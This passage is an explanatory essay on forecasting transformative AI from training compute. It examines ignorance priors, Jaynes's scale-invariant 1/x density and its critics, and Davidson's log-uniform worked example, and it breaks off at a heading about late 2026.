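# Ignorance priors over the compute needed for transformative AI, and when to use them

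## Forecasting AI by the computing power it needs

Compute-based forecasting estimates when advanced AI will arrive by comparing the amount of computation that would be enough to train it with the amount that developers can afford in a given year. The first amount is harder to estimate. Nobody has measured it, and published guesses differ by a factor of about a hundred quadrillion. Some forecasters have responded by using an ignorance prior, a probability distribution that favours no value over another before the evidence comes in.

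### Transformative AI and AGI

The most common target of these forecasts is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The term means AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added more concrete descriptions, and AI that meets any one of them counts as transformative. One is AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that transforms the world. Another is AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers. A third is AI-based surveillance or weapons that drive a change of the same size.

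A profitable AI product that millions of people use does not by itself count as transformative AI. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) uses a version that statisticians could check, dating transformative AI to the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak. To cover stranger cases, it also accepts the same jump in world energy consumption or a fall in the human population below one billion.

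Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), defines it as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A collection of narrow systems working together would count. Karnofsky expected that almost anything meeting a definition like this would also be transformative, but that AI could be transformative without meeting it. In his example, AI that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while remaining poor at much else. So transformative AI probably needs no more compute than AGI, and a forecast of one can't automatically be used as a forecast of the other.

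### Counting computation

Forecasters measure the computation needed in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, going from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP is an increase of three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold.

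Training compute is the number of FLOP that developers use to train a finished model, including both the long first stage on a broad body of data and the later fine-tuning. It excludes the experiments that come before, which can change how models compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's total including experiments was probably higher.

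For scale, training OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest language model when it came out in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than thirty such models. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data. The largest run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,700 times GPT-3's. A later run has probably passed it, because developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

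Most of these numbers are estimates. When a developer publishes a model's design and the size of its training data, analysts can count the operations. Otherwise they work from the number of chips and the length of the training run or, if they lack those, from the cost or the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, gives error bands of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones. Even a factor of 31 is only about one and a half orders of magnitude, while estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI differ by up to seventeen.

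Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated year. If a developer uses 10^27 FLOP on a run, and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2023, the run's effective compute is 10^28 FLOP in 2023 terms. A forecaster can instead keep the physical figure and divide the requirement by ten, but doing both counts the same progress twice. A compute requirement means little unless it specifies the year of the algorithms it assumes, since a system that would take 10^30 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms would take fewer with 2026 algorithms.

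### The two parts of the forecast

Epoch AI's 2023 framework focuses on compute, although AI also needs data and ideas. Its case is partly historical. Impressive results tended to come only after computing became cheap enough for fairly simple methods to work, though researchers had once expected general AI to come from the right theory of intelligence. Systems such as GPT-4 would have been unaffordable in 1980. Data seemed a lesser obstacle because an efficient training run scales up the model and its data together, so data needs grow only about half as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also suggested, tentatively, that progress in algorithms may depend on hardware, if testing new ideas takes large experiments. Someone who thinks data or a missing idea is the real obstacle can still use the method by assigning much of their probability to very high compute requirements, or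 to no amount of compute being enough.

The forecast then has two parts. The first is a probability distribution over the compute requirement, the unknown amount of training compute that would suffice with the algorithms of a stated year. The second is a projection of the effective compute available for one training run in each future year, which Epoch AI builds from three trends: spending on the largest runs, the computation that a dollar buys, and the progress of algorithms. Write R for the requirement and C(Y) for the effective compute available in year Y. Then

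P(arrival by year Y) = P(R ≤ C(Y)).

The chance that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the chance that the computing power it requires is no more than developers can afford that year.

Epoch AI's 2023 framework, for example, centres the requirement on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP has about a 2% chance of being enough. The chance rises to 16% at 10^29, 50% at 10^32 and 84% at 10^35. A projection of when available compute will reach each level converts these chances into a forecast by calendar year. The forecast depends heavily on the centre of the curve. Moving it from 10^32 to 10^30 with the same spread raises the chance at 10^29 from 16% to 37%.

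Transformative AI may not arrive as soon as enough compute is available. Regulation, war or a shortage of some special kind of data could delay it, while AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward. The formula treats compute as the last thing missing, so a forecaster has to adjust for these other factors separately.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Forecasters update these distributions with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. They multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 100% gives the posterior, which is the probability they should give each hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

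Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute needed for transformative AI could be within the range of past training runs, within the next thousandfold increase, or beyond that. No transformative AI has appeared so far. If past runs had used enough compute, this would be surprising but possible, because developers might have used the compute badly. Suppose the forecaster puts the likelihood of seeing no transformative AI at 25% in that case, and at 100% in the other two.

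| Where the requirement lies | Prior | Likelihood of no success so far | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach of past runs | 40% | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| Within the next thousandfold | 20% | 100% | 20% | 29% |
| Further off | 40% | 100% | 40% | 57% |

The products add up to 70%, and dividing each by 70% gives the last column. Because of the failure so far, the first hypothesis loses most of its weight, which goes to the other two in proportion to the weights they already had.

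The middle row also shows the difference between an unconditional probability and a conditional one. Before any training run, this forecaster gave a 20% chance that the requirement lay in that middle stretch. Given that past runs have not produced transformative AI, the chance is 29%. Published forecasts do not always make clear which kind of probability they give. Davidson's headline probability of AGI by 2036 is shorthand for the probability of AGI by 2036 given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

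A forecast can also be conditional on the future going smoothly. In May 2023, Epoch AI's framework implied that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, assuming no substantial delays and no disaster such as a major war. The median was about 20 years once regulation, other delays and doubts about the model itself were taken into account. Two forecasts can therefore seem to disagree only because they assume different conditions.

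### Why the requirement is so uncertain

The low end of the published range comes from the human brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, published a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain's processing. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in growing to adulthood. The high end, about 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate of the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, used it in a 2020 report on such "biological anchors". The two ends are seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Even at fivefold growth a year, developers would need about 24 years to cross that gap through physical compute alone.

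The lifetime figure is relevant if training a model resembles a child learning, and the evolutionary figure is relevant if it resembles evolution's search for a brain that can learn. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with about a third of the lifetime figure, and Grok 4 with about 500 times the lifetime figure, yet neither brought a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. This counts against the simplest reading of the lifetime figure, that this much computing power is enough for transformative AI. It does much less to narrow the range above that figure.

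Estimates that don't rely on biology also come out wide. Epoch AI has estimated the requirement from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its accuracy. It reasons that a model whose scientific papers nobody could tell from human ones must be about as competent as the humans who write them. By this method, fewer than about 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would probably be enough to imitate human work over stretches longer than an average scientific manuscript. That is a soft upper bound, because a method that needs less compute may exist, and it depends on how long a stretch of reliable reasoning one thinks the job requires. The distribution centered on 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, is similarly uncertain. It puts only about two thirds of its probability between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP, a range that spans a factor of a million.

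Forecasters have little direct evidence of how much compute transformative AI requires. A single training run that produced it would set an upper bound on the requirement, but no run so far has done so, and each one suggests only that the requirement is probably larger than the compute it used. By contrast, forecasters can extrapolate available compute from a long record of prices and budgets, though they have misjudged that too.

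Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since received only a yearly note with the number of researcher-years and the amount of compute that had gone into AI research, and the news that nobody had built AGI. This person knows nothing about what the models can do and has no theory of intelligence. The thought experiment leaves out evidence that real forecasters have because its answer is meant as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of that evidence. For compute, the isolated forecaster knows roughly how large the largest run has been and that it was not enough. The prior is what this person should believe about how much more compute AGI will take.

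## What an ignorance prior is

Davidson's isolated forecaster has to turn an almost total lack of information into probabilities. The oldest rule for this is the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, although writers on probability had relied on the idea for much longer. The rule is that someone with no reason to think one outcome more likely than another should give them equal probability. Each face of a die gets a probability of one sixth. A quantity that could lie anywhere between 1 and 2 gets a uniform distribution, in which intervals of equal length have equal probability.

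The rule assumes that beliefs need reasons, so we should be equally confident in possibilities we have equal reason to believe. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), regards this as close to a platitude. Dice make the rule look safer than it is, though, because a gambler also knows that a die is physically symmetrical. Nobody knows of a similar symmetry among the amounts of compute that might be enough for transformative AI, so a forecaster who applies the rule there relies only on having no reason to favor one amount over another.

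### Where indifference breaks down

The rule gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be listed in more than one way. In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Treating the three as equally likely gives France a probability of 1/3. Listing the possibilities as France and the British Isles gives France 1/2, on the same information.

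The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because each can be described in endless ways. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm. Indifference over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less. But the volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1, so indifference over volumes gives 1/8.

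The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known case in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on its edge, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The physicist Edwin Jaynes lists three answers in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). The chord is long enough exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the circle's centre. Half the possible distances from the centre are in this range, so a uniform distribution over distance gives 1/2. The region within half a radius is only a quarter of the circle's area, so a uniform distribution over the midpoint's position gives 1/4. A uniform distribution over the angles at which the line meets the circle gives 1/3.

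The compute requirement has the same problem on a far larger scale. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement lies between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, a range of twenty orders of magnitude. A uniform distribution over FLOP puts 90% of the probability between 10^40 and 10^41, because those numbers make up 90% of the range, while a uniform distribution over the exponent puts 5% there.

Another natural description is the number of transformative systems that a fixed stock of 10^41 FLOP could train. That number is 1 if each system needs 10^41 FLOP and 10^20 if each needs 10^21. A uniform distribution over it puts 90% of the probability on requirements between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, at the bottom of the range.

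| Uniform distribution over | Chance of 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | Chance of 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | about 10^-19 | 90% | 5 × 10^40 FLOP |
| The exponent | 5% | 5% | 10^31 FLOP |
| Systems per 10^41 FLOP | 90% | about 10^-19 | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |

All three distributions come from applying the same rule to the same information, but the choice between them would decide the forecast. A uniform distribution over FLOP gives a one in a hundred billion chance that the requirement is below 10^30 FLOP. A uniform distribution over the number of systems would have given a training run of GPT-3's size a better than 99% chance of being enough.

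### A prior that doesn't depend on the units

The main fix is to require that the prior stay the same when the units change. Jaynes argued for this in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), starting from the principle that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes then reasoned that if switching units made the problem look different, we must already have known something about the quantity's scale. Complete ignorance of scale therefore means that changing the units doesn't change our state of knowledge.

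This condition is enough to fix the prior. Suppose one forecaster counts the requirement in FLOP, calls it x, and gives it the probability density f(x). Another uses a different unit and gets the number ax, where a is the conversion factor. (If the unit is a thousand FLOP, a is 1/1000.) Call the second forecaster's density g. Both are describing the same possibilities, so they must give the same probability to the same small interval:

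f(x) dx = g(ax) d(ax), which means that f(x) = a g(ax).

This holds for any change of units, whatever the forecasters know. If they are also equally ignorant, consistency requires them to use the same function, so that g = f and

f(x) = a f(ax) for every positive a.

Setting x to 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. Since a can be any positive number, the density must have the form

f(x) = c/x,

where c is a constant. The probability that the requirement lies between two amounts A and B is then c ln(B/A), which depends only on their ratio. Going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP has the same probability as going from 10^40 to 10^41, and so does every other tenfold step. This is the log-uniform distribution, the middle row of the table.

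The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys had proposed the same density in the 1930s for another reason. If a positive quantity has this density, so does its square, its cube or any other power. This property removes some of the contradictions. If the factory's cubes have sides between 0.5 and 2 cm, their volumes lie between 0.125 and 8 cubic centimetres, and the 1/x density gives a side of 1 cm or less a probability of 1/2 whether we work with sides or volumes. Likewise, a forecaster who uses the 1/x density gets the same forecast whether they apply it to the compute per system or to the number of systems that a stock of compute could train.

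### Why the density needs limits

The repair fails for the factory as van Fraassen described it, where the sides can be as small as we like. Under the 1/x density, the interval from 1 to 2 cm has the same probability as the interval from 0.5 to 1 cm, the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 cm, and so on. The total is therefore infinite if each interval has positive probability, and zero if each has none. The same problem arises when the quantity has no upper limit. Because ln(B/A) grows without limit as A shrinks towards zero or B grows, no choice of c makes the total equal one. Statisticians call such a density an improper prior.

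Improper priors are often harmless because data can supply the missing limits. For compute, the data so far supply only the lower limit. Learning that 5 × 10^26 FLOP was not enough rules out smaller amounts, but it leaves infinitely many orders of magnitude above, each with the same weight. Only a success would set an upper limit. Jaynes found a similar pattern for an unknown probability of success, where the distribution that starts from complete ignorance remains improper until the trials include at least one success and one failure. No one has yet built transformative AI, so the forecaster has to choose the upper limit.

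Jaynes kept the method despite the infinite total. He saw complete ignorance as an idealisation, like a point in geometry, and thought nobody was really ignorant across an infinite range. Any earthly problem would look different if its scale changed from an atom to a galaxy. He treated the 1/x density as a first step, to be combined with whatever we do know by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one that fits the facts. If we know only that the quantity lies between two limits, this gives the 1/x density between them and zero outside. Physicists learn the rule in this form. A lecture from Nuclear TALENT, a training programme in nuclear theory, describes the density as complete ignorance of a scale "within an allowed range".

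With limits of 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, the constant c is 1/ln(10^20), or about 0.022, and each order of magnitude gets 5% of the probability. Raising the upper limit to 10^61 FLOP cuts each share to 2.5% and moves the median from 10^31 to 10^41 FLOP. Scale invariance doesn't determine the upper limit, so a forecaster who follows Jaynes's reasoning exactly can still shift the median by a factor of ten billion by choosing a different one. Any finite upper limit also gives zero probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough, unless the forecaster sets some probability aside for it.

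### Jaynes's case for objective priors

Jaynes hoped that priors built this way would be as objective as any other probabilities in statistics. He was arguing partly against Leonard Savage's "personalistic" school, which allowed two reasonable people with the same information to hold different priors. Jaynes thought this made statistics a branch of psychology. He also thought it would be a mistake to reject the idea of complete ignorance because it is vague, since any full theory of inference needs it, much as arithmetic needs zero.

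His best evidence was Bertrand's circle. Jaynes argued that we should look for equivalent problems rather than equally likely events. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, so if it has a definite answer, that answer must stay the same when the circle shrinks or moves a little. A uniform distribution over angles fails this test when the circle shrinks, and one over area fails when it moves. Only a uniform distribution over distance passes both tests, and it gives an answer of 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws at a 5-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

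Philosophers still disagree about whether this settles the paradox. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* distinguishes two strategies for resolving it. Jaynes followed the "well-posing" strategy, which tries to show that the question has one right answer. Louis Marinoff is the main defender of the "distinction" strategy, which treats the competing answers as answers to different questions. Shackel argues that Marinoff's attempt fails.

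The straw tosses give little support for an ignorance prior over the compute requirement. They are evidence that a distribution derived from symmetry can predict frequencies when nobody controls the tosses finely enough to favour one result. The compute requirement is a single unknown number, so nobody can draw 128 of them and compare the results with the prior. Jaynes also accepted that having no reason to prefer one event over another doesn't make them happen equally often. For compute, that leaves the consistency argument, which Norton attacks.

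### Norton's objection

Jaynes illustrated the argument with two observers whose clocks run at different rates. Because both are completely ignorant of the time scale of some process, he reasoned, they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same prior. Norton replies that their states of knowledge differ. If one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the second observer's numbers will be sixty times as large. Norton accepts that this difference is probably too slight to matter, but then the derivation depends on a judgment of plausibility instead of an exact symmetry.

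For compute, the derivation has a bigger gap. The argument from units establishes the 1/x density only if the forecaster has no other amount of compute to compare the requirement with. Real forecasters have several, such as the roughly 10^24 FLOP of a human childhood or the size of the largest training run. A forecaster might believe that the requirement is probably within a hundredfold of the childhood figure. That belief is the same whatever unit compute is measured in, so unit invariance doesn't rule out this or any other belief about the ratio between the requirement and a known amount of compute. To get the log-uniform prior, the forecaster must also assume that none of these known amounts is informative.

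Norton's deeper objection is that complete ignorance has too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy. Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1 and turns back into x under the same formula. Neither description has a feature the other lacks, so we should use the same distribution for both, which makes x as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.8. But 1 − √(2x − x²) is another description with these properties. It swaps 0.2 with 0.4 and low values with high ones, so x must also be as likely to be below 0.2 as above 0.4. Both can be true only if x has no chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from numbers other than 0.2 rules out other intervals in the same way, until no probability is left anywhere.

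To apply this to compute, let x be the fraction of the way from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, counted in orders of magnitude, so that 10^31 is 0.5. The log-uniform prior stays the same when we replace x by 1 − x, but not when we apply the square-root formula, which swaps 10^25 with 10^29. A defender of the prior can answer that nobody would measure compute that way. That seems right to most people who work with compute, but they are relying on knowledge about which descriptions are natural, so they aren't completely ignorant.

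Jaynes acknowledged the difficulty in 1973, writing that some problems may be overdetermined, with so much left unspecified that no solution can respect all the symmetries. His example was the mathematician Richard von Mises's puzzle about a mixture of water and wine in unknown proportions. Jaynes called the inability to tell which problems are well posed a major weakness of statistical practice. Norton notes that this admission is missing from Jaynes's last book, although nobody had solved the problem in the meantime.

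Norton concludes that indifference and invariance are both sound, and that the mistake is assuming that ignorance must be a probability distribution. On this view, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief, written I, in every claim that logic alone doesn't settle. France, Ireland and the British Isles all get I. A claim and its denial also get the same degree, because someone who knows nothing about a claim would be just as confident after learning that it had been swapped with its denial.

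No probability distribution can give every range the same probability. If two ranges that don't overlap each had probability p, and so did the range that combines them, then p would equal 2p, which is possible only if p is zero. But if every range had probability zero, the total probability couldn't be one.

This objection does point to something odd about the log-uniform prior. A forecaster who holds it is 95% confident that the requirement is not between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP, despite having no evidence against that range. In ordinary probability theory, a low probability can mean either that there is evidence against a claim or only that the claim is one of many possibilities. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, identifies this confusion of neutral with disconfirming evidence as Norton's central complaint against Bayesian accounts of ignorance.

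But Norton's alternative is no use for forecasting. Norton concedes that the ignorance degree, I, does not work with addition or Bayesian updating. The chance that the compute available in 2030 is enough would be I, the chance for 2050 would also be I, and a decade of failed training runs would change neither. Davidson's isolated forecaster is not completely ignorant anyway, because they know how much compute has already proved insufficient. Norton's objection is therefore stronger against the name "ignorance prior" than against using such priors. Norton thinks the name should at best be "partial ignorance prior", which is accurate for compute. The question is then whether what the forecaster claims to know is true.

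### Sets of distributions

A less drastic proposal is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee that represents one person's beliefs, with each member holding one complete distribution. For a coin known to be fair, every member gives heads a probability of 1/2. For a coin of unknown bias, the members' probabilities range from 0 to 1. Someone with a single distribution would give 1/2 in both cases and so couldn't record that only the first belief is well founded.

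Sets of distributions also avoid a version of Bertrand's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, who gives two conditions for having no view about a quantity X that lies within known limits. Equal intervals of X should be treated alike, and a person with no view about X should have no view about 1/X. The set of all distributions meets both conditions, but no single distribution can. The log-uniform prior, for instance, treats X and 1/X alike but treats equal intervals of FLOP very differently.

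For the compute requirement, however, the set of all distributions is nearly as useless as Norton's single degree of belief. The forecaster described earlier lowered the chance that the requirement was within reach of past runs from 40% to 14% because of the failure so far. The set includes a distribution whose probability falls by the same amount, another whose probability falls from 73% to 40% by the same calculation, and others that end at every other probability. The set's range is therefore still 0 to 100% after the evidence, which philosophers call belief inertia.

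The usual answer is to begin with a smaller set of priors. Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the theory, thought it unsurprising that nobody can learn from a starting point of total ignorance, but argued that a slightly narrower set of priors can lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, a forecaster might accept the log-uniform shape and the lower limit of 10^21 FLOP, and include every upper limit from 10^35 to 10^50. The chance that the requirement lies below 10^31 then ranges from 34% to 71%. This range is informative, and it reflects the forecaster's lack of a good reason to choose one upper limit over another. But it depends on the limits of 10^35 and 10^50, which the forecaster also had to choose.

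Norton also rejects sets of distributions as a representation of complete ignorance. He argues that they use probabilities to imitate something that doesn't behave like probability, and that they do so imperfectly, because a set of distributions changes its form when we swap each claim with its denial. Benétreau-Dupin defends sets as a way for Bayesians to avoid unjustified neutral priors. For forecasting compute, I-valued beliefs and the set of all distributions fail for the same practical reason, so the dispute between them matters less than the choice of a narrower set.

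### Whether a decision needs one number

The standard reply is that people have to act. A funder either pays for a project or doesn't, and either choice is what we would expect from someone with certain probabilities and not others. So the funder might as well state its probabilities openly. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an online essay against this position, argues that even if we care about beliefs only because they guide decisions, we still want to know why one decision is better than another. Someone's willingness to accept a bet at certain odds does not show that the odds were reasonable.

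The philosopher Adam Elga gave a sharper version of the reply. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and bet B does the reverse. If your probabilities for heads range from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so refusing either one seems reasonable. But if you refuse both, you give up a certain gain of 5. Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both. Others then found a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged it in an erratum, though critics have pointed out that the rule gives strange results in other problems. Someone with a single probability for heads avoids this problem, because at any probability at least one of the bets is worth taking.

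If the set of priors is moderately narrow, many decisions about AI don't require a single probability. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent $50 million of damage if the compute requirement is below 10^31 FLOP and would otherwise achieve nothing. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a requirement that low is above 20%. Every probability between 34% and 71% is above 20%, so the funder can go ahead without settling on one. If the preparations would prevent only $20 million of damage, the threshold rises to 50%, which falls inside the range. The funder then needs a single probability, and can get one by choosing the log-uniform prior with a particular upper limit. That choice is a convention, and another reasonable person might choose differently.

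### What a logarithmic scale assumes

A forecaster who uses the log-uniform prior assumes that each tenfold increase in compute is about equally likely to be the one that brings transformative AI. The step from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP is as likely to do so as the step from 10^40 to 10^41, although the later step adds ten billion billion times as much computation. This is a substantive claim about AI, and it would be wrong if, say, most of the useful gains came from the first few orders of magnitude.

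There are two reasons to find a prior that is uniform over the logarithm of FLOP plausible. First, where we can estimate compute at all, our errors tend to be multiplicative, as they are for past training runs, rather than plus or minus a fixed number of FLOP. Second, a prior that is uniform over FLOP itself makes it nearly certain that the requirement is at the very top of whatever range one started with, which is absurd. Both reasons favour thinking in ratios, but someone with no information would not have them.

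Spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of the exponent gives a prior that depends on the units. If compute is measured in FLOP and the exponents run from 21 to 41, the lowest order of magnitude gets about 7% and the highest about 4%, which isn't far from the 5% each that an even spread over the exponent itself gives. If the same range is measured in units of 10^18 FLOP, the exponents run from 3 to 23, so the lowest order of magnitude gets 14% and the highest about 2%. Requiring scale invariance excludes this whole family of arbitrary priors.

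Jaynes's rule does not determine which quantity to apply it to. The years until transformative AI are also a positive quantity of unknown scale, so the same argument would put a 1/x density on the wait. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the wait is between 1 and 25 years and that compute grows fivefold every year. Each year then adds the same number of orders of magnitude, so a uniform distribution over orders of magnitude of compute is also uniform over years, and the median wait is 13 years. A second forecaster with the same information who puts the 1/x density directly on the wait gets a median of 5 years, though both have followed Jaynes's rule.

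One sensible reason to put the prior on compute rather than on the arrival date is that compute is the more basic quantity. Compute helps determine when transformative AI arrives, but the date doesn't determine how much compute it takes. This reason depends on a theory of what drives AI progress. A forecaster who thinks the main obstacle is a missing idea, which researchers might find at any time whatever their budget, would have as good a reason to put the prior on years of research.

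## Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude of compute

Davidson's 2021 report mostly uses another kind of prior, but it includes a short worked example of a log-uniform prior over compute. Davidson spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between two biological estimates and calculates the chance of AGI by 2036. The example is simple enough to redo by hand. Davidson also has to choose where the range begins and ends, which Jaynes's argument does not specify.

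### From two biological estimates to 4% per order of magnitude

The range starts at 10^21 FLOP, and the model gives no probability to lower requirements. Davidson gets this minimum from what he calls the brain debugging hypothesis, which holds that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power to run as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to fix bugs. Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, and two weeks is about a million seconds, so the total is about 10^21 FLOP.

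The range ends at 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Evolution produced general intelligence without aiming for it, so developers with that much compute could probably produce it too. Davidson still assigns 20% probability to requirements above 10^41 FLOP, including the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough.

The other 80% goes evenly to the twenty orders of magnitude in between, so each gets 4%.

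Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior only to people who think AGI is very likely by the time developers use as much compute as evolution did. His main framework, which treats past effort as a series of failed trials, has a long tail and fits poorly with a confident upper limit. Suppose a forecaster rules out anything below 10^20 FLOP and is 90% confident that 10^40 is enough. To fit those beliefs, the main framework has to assign a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23 FLOP and more than 75% by 10^29. A log-uniform prior fitted to the same beliefs gives about 14% and 41%.

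### Updating on GPT-3 and projecting to 2036

When Davidson wrote, the largest training run was GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude above the lower end of the range. GPT-3 was not AGI, so the probability on those 2.5 orders, about 10% of the total, drops to zero. Dividing the rest by 90% raises the probability on each remaining order from 4% to 4.4%, and the probability above 10^41 FLOP from 20% to 22%.

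The forecast then depends on how many more orders developers will cross by 2036. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold, which contributes two orders. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million, spending adds another 1.3 orders, and if it costs $100 billion, spending adds 4.3. The totals are 3.3 and 6.3 orders, so

3.3 × 4.4% ≈ 15% and 6.3 × 4.4% ≈ 28%.

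Davidson's main text gives 15% and 29%. In a footnote, he does the same calculation and gets 28% for the higher figure, so the one-point difference is probably due to rounding. He also says there that 2.7 orders of magnitude had already been crossed, which doesn't match his other figures. For that to be right, GPT-3 would have had to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but he puts it at about 300 times the lower end in another footnote, as above. With 2.7 orders crossed, each remaining order gets 4.5% instead of 4.4%, and the answers are still 15% and 28%.

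A bigger simplification is that the model treats spending as unrelated to the amount of compute required. Davidson thought spending $100 billion was plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising and profitable systems. If someone does spend that much, AGI is probably closer than the prior alone suggests, so 28% may be too low for that scenario and 15% may be too high for the lower-spending one.

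Averaging the two spending scenarios gives 22%, while the other three compute-based models in the report gave averages between 11% and 18%. The average here is higher partly because this model starts at 10^21 FLOP, a level that developers had passed only recently, so it counts far fewer failures than a model that starts in 1956.

### Why the next order of magnitude keeps getting likelier

Under this model, each failure raises the chance that the next tenfold increase will succeed. After k orders have failed, the remaining probability is (100 − 4k)%. The next order holds 4% of the original total, so its conditional probability is 4/(100 − 4k).

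| Orders crossed without AGI | Largest run so far | Chance that the next order is enough | Chance that the requirement is above 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^21 FLOP | 4.0% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.4% | 22% |
| 6 | 10^27 FLOP | 5.3% | 26% |
| 10 | 10^31 FLOP | 6.7% | 33% |
| 15 | 10^36 FLOP | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 10^40 FLOP | 17% | 83% |

This follows from believing in an upper end. Someone who is fairly sure that their keys are in one of twenty rooms should grow more hopeful about the next room as they search, because fewer rooms are left. They should also grow more suspicious that the keys are not in the house. The last column shows the equivalent probability for compute, that the requirement lies outside the range. Both probabilities rise because each failure rules out an order of magnitude, and its probability is spread over the remaining possibilities. Without the 20%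 reserve, the last order of magnitude would be certain to succeed if all the others had failed.

Whether the rise is sensible depends on how much one trusts the upper end of the range. One of Davidson's common-sense constraints on any forecast is that success in the next year should be less likely after 500 years of failure than after 50. The log-uniform model breaks the equivalent rule for compute. Someone who accepts the evolutionary estimate can reply that the two cases differ, since nobody knows how many years would be enough, while evolution gives some reason to think that 10^41 FLOP would be. But that estimate is not accurate to within an order of magnitude, so the sharp rise just below 10^41 FLOP comes more from the model's hard cutoff than from any belief about AI.

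The chance per order of magnitude rises only from 4.4% to 5.3% between GPT-3's level of compute and 10^27 FLOP, so a forecaster who held it constant would get nearly the same answer for the next few orders. But the rise matters a great deal for forecasts about 10^38 FLOP.

### The same calculation in late 2026

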